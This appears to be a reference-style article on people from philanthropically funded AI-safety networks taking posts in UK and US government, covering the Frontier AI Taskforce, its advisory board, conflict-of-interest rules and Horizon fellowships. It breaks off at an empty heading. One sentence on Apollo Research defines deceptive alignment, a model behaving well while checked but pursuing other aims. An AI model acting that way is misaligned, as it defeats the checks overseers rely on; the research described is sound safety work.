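# Staff from philanthropically funded AI safety networks in the UK and US governments

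## The funders, the network and the ways into government

A few philanthropies concerned with the dangers of advanced AI employed or funded people who later took posts in and around the UK and US governments. The moves came from 2019 on, most visibly in 2023 and 2024. Some people became officials, some worked in congressional offices and federal agencies while a non-profit paid their salaries, and others advised from think tanks that the same philanthropies supported. Over the same period, both governments founded institutes to test the most capable AI models.

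Supporters of AI safety research sometimes say that governments examined the field's argument and adopted it, and cite this as outside confirmation. Critics answer that the people who adopted it came from the field itself. The best-known statement of this criticism is Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023. Bordelon described fellows in Senate offices, agencies and think tanks whose salaries came from one funder, Open Philanthropy, and wrote that researchers affiliated with the effective altruism movement "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's AI newsletter, described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington." Judging the criticism requires more detail than either article's headline claim gives, especially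 about who paid each person and who chose them.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Quantifying the good they could do led part of the movement to focus on existential risks, which are events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They reasoned that the loss would be so large that even a small reduction in its probability is worth a lot of money and many careers. Longtermism, a closely related view, gives great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.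 Many adherents came to see advanced AI as one of the largest existential risks and went to work on it, some of them at AI companies.

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and housing. Other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025.

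Open Philanthropy says that from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" by supporting researchers and organisations. The grants that Politico listed include $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, tens of millions to think tanks, and $5.2 million in late 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public letter on the risk of human extinction the following May. If the claim is even roughly true, it both supports and complicates the criticism, because a government looking in 2023 for people with several years' work on catastrophic AI risk would have found that many of them had at some point taken Open Philanthropy's money, whether or not anyone had planned it.

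The funder also explains on the page why it cares about government. It argues that the market underinvests in safety because companies at the frontier collect the rewards of faster AI while others bear much of the risk, and that there is only "a narrow window to implement technical and policy safeguards." It adds that when a goal is hard to measure, such as lowering the probability of catastrophe, it uses intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. A supply of trained people in policy jobs would be an obvious intermediate goal.

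### An openly stated aim

80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, has urged readers towards these jobs for years. *Working in US AI policy*, which the charity published in 2019 and revised in July 2023, argues that "a significant number of people" should prepare for jobs in American policy that bear on AI's long-term effects and possible catastrophes. When the charity announced the original article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, it said the article drew on conversations with senior US officials, other federal employees and congressional staff.

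The argument was partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that chances to change policy open and close quickly, and that someone already inside can act when one opens. It adds that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of it. The guide also lists drawbacks, including that many posts are partisan and that the risk of doing harm by accident is higher than on most other paths in AI governance. The advice is still current. 80,000 Hours published *The US AI policy landscape*, which names five institutions as the most likely places to have an effect, in November 2025, and sent *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) to a newsletter list of over 500,000.

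Open Philanthropy went further and paid for placements. It wrote on the same forum that its Technology Policy Fellowship, launched in 2021, aimed "to help grow the community of people working at the intersection of US policy" and its own longtermist work. Fellows would go to executive branch offices, congressional offices or think tanks. Open Philanthropy expected the work in Congress to include "drafting legislation" and educating members on technology. The first class of 15 started placements in the summer of 2022, on a budget of about $2.9 million, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022).

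The organisers were also open about their preferences. Answering questions on the forum, the Technology Policy Fellowship team compared the programme with TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The one difference they named was that they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's long-term focus. One application prompt asked candidates how their interests and plans fitted the funder's goals. A later description, from August 2022, also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not require a particular worldview. Spokespeople told Politico in 2023 that neither Open Philanthropy nor Horizon, the non-profit that took over the programme, screened candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

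"Covertly" is a poor word for the strategy, because anyone could read about it on a public website. The complaint is stronger when applied to individual placements, since a lobbyist or constituent who met a fellow in a Senate office had no easy way to learn who funded the job. A careers guide is also only evidence of what its writers wanted, not of how many officials took posts because of it or what they did there.

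### Five kinds of tie

Ties to this network differ in how much influence they give outsiders over a person's current work in government. A salary that the network pays while the person is in government gives the most, because the payer can end it and the fellow may want it renewed. A past job at the funder, or at an organisation it supports, gives less because the pay has stopped, but friendships and habits of thought remain, and the person may hope to go back.

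Past jobs need careful interpretation in borderline cases. OpenAI took $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, so anyone who worked there afterwards has technically worked for a grantee. One of the fellows in Bordelon's article, who worked in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. Few people would treat a job at OpenAI in the 2020s as a sign of loyalty to a foundation that had once given it a grant.

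A research grant is a weaker link still. It pays for a project, usually through a university or think tank, and the researcher may have held the same views before applying, though such grants can still affect which questions people take up. Describing oneself as an effective altruist involves no money, and only the person's own words can establish it. Bordelon, a reporter, calls a RAND scientist "a well-known effective altruist", but this does not establish that the scientist identifies as one.

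The weakest tie to the network is a shared view of the risk alone. If that were enough, most Americans would count as part of the network. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

This ranking is based on how much people depend on the funder, which is a poor guide to what they believe. A convinced effective altruist on an ordinary government salary may press the funder's priorities harder than a fellow who lives on the funder's money but privately doubts those priorities. An outside salary raises a worry about conflict of interest, while identifying as an effective altruist raises a worry that the person had made up their mind before joining the government. The second worry matters at least as much to whether the government reached its own judgement.

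The phrase "connected to" can describe very different links. In Politico's account, the links between Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic were Moskovitz's part in a $124 million investment in 2021, a seat on the company's board for Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy officer, and personal relationships, including the marriage of Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. An investment could give a funder a financial reason to want certain rules. A marriage might explain trust between two organisations, but it is not a payment. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the idea of pecuniary motives was "misguided". Moskovitz pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy. Those replies address a charge about money but not one about shared conviction,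 and a reader told only that someone is "connected to" the network cannot tell which charge is being made.

### Five routes into government

How a person enters government determines who pays them, who selects them and how much the public can find out. The arrangements in the United States are roughly as follows.

| Route | Who pays | Who selects | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The government | The government | Financial disclosure reports from senior staff |
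| Secondment to an agency | The home employer, the agency or both | The agency, with the consent of the home employer and the employee | A written agreement, including the split of costs |
| Outside-paid fellowship in Congress | The sponsor | The sponsor chooses its fellows; the member or committee chooses whom to take | Senate: a public report of the source and amount of pay. House: no public report |
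| Advisory seat | Often nobody; sometimes the government | The minister or agency that wants the advice | Varies; often a report of interests to the agency |
| Advice from a funded think tank | The think tank's donors | The think tank hires; officials decide whom to consult | No report under the fellowship rules |

Direct hire brings the most authority, and by law it ends the strongest tie to the network, which is being paid by it for the work. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management, says the laws on federal employees' conduct include a ban on taking pay for government work from anyone but the government. The Senate also limits outside earnings, and in 2021 staff paid $132,552 or more could earn at most $29,595 from outside sources, according to the Senate Ethics Committee (2021). A direct hire may still bring a past job, an old grant or a settled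 opinion.

#### Secondment and the 1970 Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people on secondment from state governments, universities and eligible non-profits. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The agency may pay all, part or none of the cost. OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay the larger share. Oddly, this would imply that a philanthropy's grantee benefits more than the agency when it lends someone and pays the full cost.

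A non-profit qualifies only if one of its principal functions is providing professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency certifies this, and other agencies may then rely on the certificate. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the application to include articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of tax status and evidence of what the organisation does, but not a list of donors.

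The lender must have employed the person in a career position for at least 90 days, so a programme that recruits people in order to lend them must first employ them for that long. While on loan, they are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, including the ban on acting in matters where their own organisation has a financial interest. They may lead a project but may not rate or discipline federal staff. OPM also tells agencies not to offer them permanent jobs, since the scheme is not meant to help people change careers. It is hard to tell how closely agencies follow these rules, because the agencies hold the agreements themselves, and the GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that OPM lacked complete and accurate data on how they use the scheme.

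#### Fellows in Congress

Politico reported that the 1970 Act lets non-profits pay fellows "working on Capitol Hill or in the federal government." That is correct for agencies, but the text of the law does not support it for the congressional offices in the article. The definition of "Federal agency" in Title 5 of the U.S. Code covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a list of legislative bodies that includes the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or members' personal offices. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not much like the bodies listed, and each chamber has its own rules for fellows paid by outside organizations.

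The U.S. Code treats a state or local employee on detail under the Act as an employee of the host agency under ethics law, even while the home employer still pays them. OPM applies the same conflict-of-interest rules to people from non-profits. Fellows in Congress work under a different system.

In 1977 the US House of Representatives banned "unofficial office accounts", private supplements to the public money that members receive for staff and expenses. The commission that proposed the ban had concluded that private parties should not pay for the House's official business. A select committee then extended the ban to free labour, but exempted fellowships that mainly educate the fellow and give no undue advantage to special interests. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) still includes a 1990 letter setting out this history.

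Under the exception, members may select or approve the fellows who join their offices but may not raise money for the programme. They must not give a fellow duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, beyond broadening the fellow's knowledge. In the House Ethics Committee's example, a drug-company scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee on her company's pay if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The Ethics Committee concedes that the House technically cannot enforce its rules against people it does not employ, including fellows paid by others. It recommends that offices ask these fellows to agree to behave well.

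The Senate requires more paperwork. Under Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual*, anyone who works full-time for an office for more than 90 days in a year without being a government employee must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The supervisor must report the source and amount of any outside pay when the work begins, when it ends and at the end of each quarter, unless the work takes less than eight hours a week or lasts no more than four weeks. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational.

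Compliance with the ethics rules for congressional fellows was poor in the years before Open Philanthropy's fellowship began. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog that itself places fellows in Congress, reviewed the required forms for its report *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. Of 442 supervisors' reports from April 2016 to July 2018, about 14% omitted the source of the fellow's pay and about 14% omitted the amount. AAAS listed 230 Senate placements for 2008 to 2018, and only 30% of the fellows in them had filed both required forms.

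The form must name the organisation that pays the fellow, but not that organisation's donors. POGO gave the example of an institute for Asian Pacific American politics whose fellows correctly listed the institute as their source of pay, although its sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. Similarly, a Senate form that lists Horizon is complete without mentioning Open Philanthropy.

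It is also unclear what counts as a benefit to the sponsor. Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests, and he saw a conflict in Horizon's case because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine's denial of a financial motive answers Stretton's concern about those ties better than his concern about policy interests. The House's own example is of a company with products to sell, which is a poor fit for a foundation whose goal is the policy itself. A strict reading of "indirect benefit" would bar an AI fellow with an AI-safety sponsor from almost all work on AI, while a looser one would forbid little as long as no money changes hands. The manual has no example that shows which reading is correct.

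#### Advisers and think tanks

Outside advisers leave fewer public records. A part-time adviser to a US agency who has "special government employee" status normally files a confidential report of financial interests with the agency. A think-tank researcher who briefs an official files nothing under the fellowship rules, because the researcher has not joined the office. Anyone who wants to know who funds the researcher has to check the grant pages of the funder or the think tank.

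Advice can become a form of staffing, however. In 1997 a House ethics subcommittee considered an outside organisation's paid employee who had regularly advised Representative Newt Gingrich and attended official meetings. According to the House Ethics Committee, the subcommittee found that such "regular, routine, and ongoing assistance" could create the appearance of mixing official and unofficial resources, but brought no charge over it because the activity had already stopped. Researchers at RAND and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), two think tanks with large Open Philanthropy grants, gave Congress testimony and occasional briefings, which fall well short of such regular assistance.

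## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the institute it became

Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce was a small body that used most of the routes into government. It hired some researchers directly, borrowed others on secondment and gave outsiders advisory seats. The government ran the recruitment, and the Taskforce's costs went through a department's ordinary accounts. Critics in Britain therefore complained less about who paid the staff than about which experts ministers had picked and what those experts already believed.

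### From the white paper to the summit

In March 2023 the British government's white paper on AI regulation gave existential risk only a few words. A month later Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, in which he warned that a few companies were racing to build extremely powerful AI with little public oversight. By June he was chair of the government's new Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses.)

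In May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026, traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak remembers the three telling him that AI was improving faster and faster, that it would change government, employment and national security, and that the speed had surprised them too. In June, the government announced that Britain would host the first global AI Safety Summit.

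On 7 September the Taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Sunak said on 26 October that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute, and a week later he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. There he announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their systems, although Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found that the announcement gave few details.

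Most of the researchers, advisers and partner organisations arrived after Sunak had decided to act, so their presence inside government cannot be the reason he did. It could still have affected what the Taskforce studied and whose advice it took. People in the network may also have influenced Sunak from outside government, through think tanks, public letters or the AI companies, but showing that would require separate evidence.

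The government also made its public case in terms that owed little to effective altruism. In the first progress report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on the day it changed its name, Hogarth pointed to AI systems that could write software well enough to worsen cyberattacks or model biology well enough to worsen biological threats. Intelligence officials would have seen both threats as part of their work. The phrase "existential risk" does not appear in that report or in the second, published on 30 October. The Taskforce did, however, plan to show summit delegates demonstrations on loss of human control, a central worry of the AI safety field, along with misuse, societal harm and unpredictable progress.

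### The researchers

Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The Taskforce was housed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). When he arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. After 11 weeks Hogarth claimed a total of over 50 years. Seven weeks later, his *Frontier AI Taskforce: second progress report* put the total at 150.

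The 50-year total is a rough measure because Hogarth gave no headcount, so it could mean five senior people or fifteen junior ones. It also doesn't show how much time each person gave to the government. Yarin Gal, the research director, for example, remained an associate professor at Oxford. The figures do support Hogarth's main point that the department had almost nobody who could test an advanced AI model and had to find such people quickly. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

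The lone researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join the department in April 2023 after Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, recruited him. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. Rajkumar was in government before Sunak met the company heads, so he is the main exception to the pattern of placements coming after the change in policy. However, Hogarth's account of his recruitment mentions no funding from the network, and the journalists who later investigated the Taskforce for Byline Times did not include him among the people who concerned them.

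David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, led a group working on deep learning and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He was to work with the Taskforce while it planned its research before the summit. Hogarth did not name most of the other researchers, but he listed five of their previous employers: Microsoft, DeepMind, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. Open Philanthropy had funded the last three, so researchers from those groups were connected to it through a past job. The list does not show what share of the team had such a connection, because Hogarth did not say how many people came from each employer.

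The Taskforce's recruitment probably favoured people who already believed AI was dangerous. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the second report. In 2026 the institute's staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Indian Express reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who give up that much are unlikely to have joined for the money, but they are quite likely to have arrived convinced that the work is urgent, and this would be true even if Open Philanthropy had never funded any researchers' work.

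Some recruits came from outside the part of the field that worries most about catastrophe. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Rumman Chowdhury would help develop its work on social impacts. Chowdhury had run Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability.

### The first advisory board

Two journalistic investigations looked at the people around the Taskforce. Laurie Clarke published the first, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, in Politico in September 2023. The Citizens, a non-profit that does journalism on democracy, data and disinformation, produced the second shortly before the summit. The table combines their findings with the posts Hogarth listed for the seven initial board members.

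| Board member | Post in September 2023 | Reported tie to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at Université de Montréal and founder of Mila, an AI research institute | Research grant: $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy to Mila (The Citizens) |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Past role: technical adviser to Open Philanthropy (The Citizens) |
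| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board, Sunak's joint representative for the summit and chair of the research agency ARIA | No salary or grant; an appeal to an effective altruist audience (Politico) |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | None |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | None |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | None |
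| Helen Stokes-Lampard | General practitioner and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | None |

Three of the seven were national security officials, and only two, Bengio and Christiano, had a reported link to the network's money. Bengio's link was slight, because the grant went to a large institute that Google also funded, and he was already one of the world's best-known AI researchers. Christiano's link was much closer, and he later held a post at the UK institute's American counterpart.

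Bordelon's later claim that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts does not fit this board. The claim is easier to defend for the outside researchers who advised on catastrophic risk. Board membership may be a poor guide to influence. A GCHQ director with an agency to run has less time to discuss how to test a language model than a researcher who works mainly on that, so two specialists could have had more influence on the technical programme than three officials. Neither progress report includes a record of the board's discussions that would settle this.

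### The partner organisations

Hogarth's first list of partnerships had four main entries:

- ARC Evals, the part of Christiano's organisation that tested AI models for dangerous abilities
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company
- the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology
- the Center for AI Safety

Clarke reported that funders linked to effective altruism had supported three of the four. By elimination, the exception was presumably Trail of Bits.

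That claim is plausible, and if anything Clarke's count was low. In the entry on ARC Evals, Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce would also work with Redwood Research and a team at RAND, both of which Open Philanthropy had funded. If Clarke had included these two, her count would have been five of six.

By 30 October the Taskforce had grown its list of partners to 11. The additions included Faculty, a British AI company; Advai, a firm that tests AI systems; Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy; and OpenMined, a non-profit building software that gives researchers controlled access to data and models. Apollo Research, also new, was closer to the original group. It studied deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while people are checking it but has other aims, and helped the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. "Three of four" therefore describes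 the partnerships of early September 2023 and is wrong as a description of the later institute.

The Taskforce's partners had different roles. The Collective Intelligence Project's two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined on secondment, which would have given them regular access to officials. Dan Hendrycks and his team at the Center for AI Safety were to help the Taskforce reach the wider scientific community before the summit. Hogarth did not say what the government paid any partner or who covered the secondees' salaries.

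The Taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals raises a more ordinary concern about conflicts of interest. Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and ARC Evals was part of the organisation he had co-founded. That would deserve scrutiny even if neither had anything to do with effective altruism. The Taskforce also had a practical reason to choose ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Few other groups had done that. Hogarth argued that "a neutral third party" should develop such tests so that AI companies did not assess their own models. An outside non-profit could be neutral towards the companies and still hold firm views on how dangerous AI was.

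### What Politico reported

Clarke also reported that Krueger had received a research grant, that Jess Whittlestone was due to be seconded to the government, and that Clifford had appealed to an effective altruist audience to join the government. Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks.

The Citizens' list of grants supports the claim about Krueger. Neither progress report names Whittlestone, so the reports cannot confirm that her secondment went ahead or what she did if it did. Clifford's appeal shows that someone close to the prime minister wanted more effective altruists in government. It does not show that he was one himself, and he may have been recruiting wherever he could find people who knew about AI.

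Clarke inferred the larger claim, that people worried about existential risk were shaping Sunak's plans, from these links and the speed of the change since March. The government denied it, and Clarke's article also included replies from Whittlestone and Open Philanthropy. The funder answered a similar accusation in the United States two years later, when David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, attacked its spending on warnings about AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum." That is a fair answer to the claim that only the funder's grantees are worried, but it is less useful against Clarke's claim, which was about how one government's leaders had come to share the view.

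Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, told Clarke, however, that changing events had caused the shift, rather than lobbying. The timing partly supports him. Sunak's own account centres on what three company heads told him about their technology, and a prime minister would have reason to take notice of that without a philanthropy's prompting. But some of that spring's events were also attempts to persuade, including Hogarth's essay and the public letter on extinction risk in May, which an Open Philanthropy grantee organised. The company heads were also seeking good relations with the governments that might regulate them. Belfield and Clarke may both be partly right. New AI models could have made ministers willing to listen, and the network had spent years ensuring that there were people ready to advise them.

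Luke Kemp, another Cambridge researcher on existential risk, objected to the government taking secondees from inside the field. His own work in the field makes it hard to dismiss his objection as disbelief in the subject. A secondment is a closer tie than a past job because the secondee normally returns to the lending organisation and, while in government, may help officials assess any proposals it makes.

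Expertise was scarce, as DSIT's single frontier AI researcher shows, but that is a stronger defence of hiring technical staff from these networks than of hiring policy advisers. In the summer of 2023 very few people knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, whereas many lawyers, economists and civil servants could have helped to plan a summit or compare options for regulation.

### What The Citizens reported

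The Citizens published its findings through Byline Times, a British newspaper. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* accused the Taskforce's members of having conflicts of interest with big technology companies. Separately, it accused the group of containing adherents of effective altruism, and it criticised the Taskforce for putting future dangers ahead of present harms.

Much of the evidence of ties to companies does not concern the network. Clifford was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, a firm he had co-founded that invests in people starting technology companies. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in the firm. Bengio's institute had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. These are financial links to a company whose models the Taskforce expected to test, and Clifford's deserved a clear public explanation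 of how the government would handle it. They do not show that either man had an obligation to Open Philanthropy.

Some of the links were very indirect. The Citizens noted that Bengio had co-founded Element AI, which the software firm ServiceNow bought, and that the Crown Prosecution Service had spent £9 million with one of ServiceNow's partners. It asked whether these links had played any role in his selection but offered no evidence that they had. Bengio's standing as a researcher is a simpler explanation for his seat.

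The findings on Krueger are more specific. The Citizens listed these grants:

- $1 million and a further $250,000 from Open Philanthropy
- $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund
- $10,000 from the EA Foundation Fund

The grants total $2.34 million, a little over half of it from Open Philanthropy. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" $2.3 million. The word "personally" suggests income, and The Citizens' fuller document does not use it. Grants of this size to a university scientist normally pay for students, staff and computing. The Citizens also wrote that Krueger had helped to obtain Open Philanthropy's grant to Mila and had worked as a freelance career mentor for 80,000 Hours. Together, these connections are a substantial tie, and Hogarth's short introduction of Krueger gave only his university post and subject.

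Other details in the two versions are wrong or overstated. Byline Times wrote that effective altruism "centres on the idea of 'earning to give'", meaning taking a well-paid job to donate. That is only one strategy within the movement, and the people in this dispute had chosen to work for the government instead. The Citizens called Krueger "core" to the Taskforce, while Hogarth had described a role in planning research before the summit. Byline Times also described Krueger as one of only two expert researchers on the Taskforce. The first progress report presents him and Gal as the two academic recruits, but by then the team had grown well beyond them.

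The choice of people is a bigger problem. Apart from Hogarth, the investigation examined Clifford, Bengio, Christiano and Krueger, but left out the other four board members, including the three national security officials. Byline Times readers would not learn that the director of GCHQ sat on the same board. The individual findings may be sound, but they cover only four people besides Hogarth, whom the investigators selected for their links, and cannot support The Citizens' statement that the group was "riddled with conflicts of interest."

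Byline Times printed no response from any of the four. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which cites Clarke's article, later took up the complaint about present harms. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, reported before the summit that critics objected to its "narrow cast list". But in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, he credited Sunak with trying to lead on the subject.

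### Conflict-of-interest rules

Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government." All appointments would follow DSIT's normal policy on conflicts of interest, and people leaving would come under the standard business appointment rules, which cover jobs officials take after government. DSIT's most senior civil servant was answerable for the Taskforce's spending. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the science secretary.

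DSIT did not reply when The Citizens asked what the policy on conflicts meant in practice. It also did not answer a question about whether Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, still had a financial interest in the company. The question was reasonable, because OpenAI had promised the Taskforce access to its models and Christiano was advising the body that would test them. The department's silence left the public with no way to check, but it is not evidence that he had such an interest or that officials had failed to ask him about it.

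On 18 October 2023 the government said, according to The Citizens, that "Ian Hogarth and DSIT" were responsible for identifying and addressing any conflict between Hogarth's interests and his public duties as chair. Byline Times quoted the same statement but left out DSIT, which made it sound as though Hogarth alone was responsible.

Hogarth had the most obvious conflict of interest, since he was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold the stake after joining. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 The Indian Express reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Later share issues would have diluted an early investor's holding, but the sale probably still cost him a great deal.

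The sale could not change Hogarth's opinion of the AI race. He had set out that opinion in a national newspaper two months before he took the job, and the government presumably appointed him partly because of it. As a possible source of bias, a research grant falls somewhere between a shareholding and an opinion. A department could require an adviser to declare grants and to stay out of decisions about the funder's other grantees, but DSIT did not say whether its policy required this of Krueger.

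### Leadership from 2023 to 2026

The institute's directors have all come from the civil service, the intelligence agencies or Downing Street. The first, Ollie Ilott, had run the domestic side of the prime minister's private office. His official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, also lists work on Brexit and COVID strategy, and an earlier job as a researcher at the Institute for Government. He became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, took over as interim director that autumn. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security. The institute had already changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

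Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete replaced him, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024, and he led the work that set up the institute and the Bletchley summit, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He had earlier advised the Conservative politician Michael Gove when Gove was education secretary, worked as digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, and founded companies that helped consumers save money.

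De Zoete's return to government raised questions about openness unrelated to effective altruism. In March 2026 he took a part-time civil service job as DSIT's adviser on AI and investment. He described himself at the time as an investor in over a hundred start-ups. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked about his hours and salary, and whether the department had advertised the job or considered anyone else. DSIT would say only that the appointment complied with the recruitment rules. The government did advertise the post of institute director publicly that summer, at a salary of up to £162,500 (Jobsgopublic, *Director AISI*).

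His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, is a career civil servant who entered through an internship scheme for students from poorer backgrounds. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the original Foundation Model Taskforce. Officials with no reported tie to the network therefore helped run the taskforce's safety work from the start.

Jade Leung had the longest-lasting influence of anyone who came to the institute from the AI safety field. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, and was its head of research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020, according to BusinessCloud. She then advised OpenAI on governance and policy, and became its governance lead in June 2022. Hogarth introduced her in October 2023 as a recruit from OpenAI. BusinessCloud wrote that she joined the institute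 as chief technology officer that month, but the institute did not announce that appointment until May 2024.

In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) said that she would divide her time between Downing Street and the institute. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) named her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that directs AI strategy and is not a revival of Hogarth's taskforce. She was also to take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

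Leung's tie to the network is a past job that ended three years before she joined the government. No one has reported that an outside funder paid her while she worked in government. But she had spent most of her career on the governance of advanced AI before she advised a prime minister on it, so she was not a newcomer recently persuaded by the evidence. The two prime ministers who kept her on, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, could judge her by her work at the institute as well as by her background. Their decisions are better evidence of her usefulness to them than Hogarth's decision to hire her is, though a prime minister may value an adviser without having tested her view of the risk.

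Staff also leave the institute for other jobs in the AI safety field. The Cooperative AI Foundation announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, who had spent two years working on strategy with the institute's executives, would become the non-profit's chief executive in October 2026. Such moves are common between governments and the industries or charities they deal with, and the business appointment rules exist because officials may think about their next employer while still in post. Institute staff who want to keep working on AI risk are most likely to move to the AI companies whose models it tests or the non-profits that the network funds.

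## Horizon fellows in Congress and federal agencies

The British government recruited the Taskforce's staff itself, whereas in Washington a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, selects specialists in AI and biotechnology for its fellowships. Horizon trains the fellows and pays them while they work full-time for Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. The host office directs the fellow's work, but Horizon decides who can become a fellow. Critics believe this gives Horizon's donors a say in legislation, which Horizon denies.

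### From application to placement

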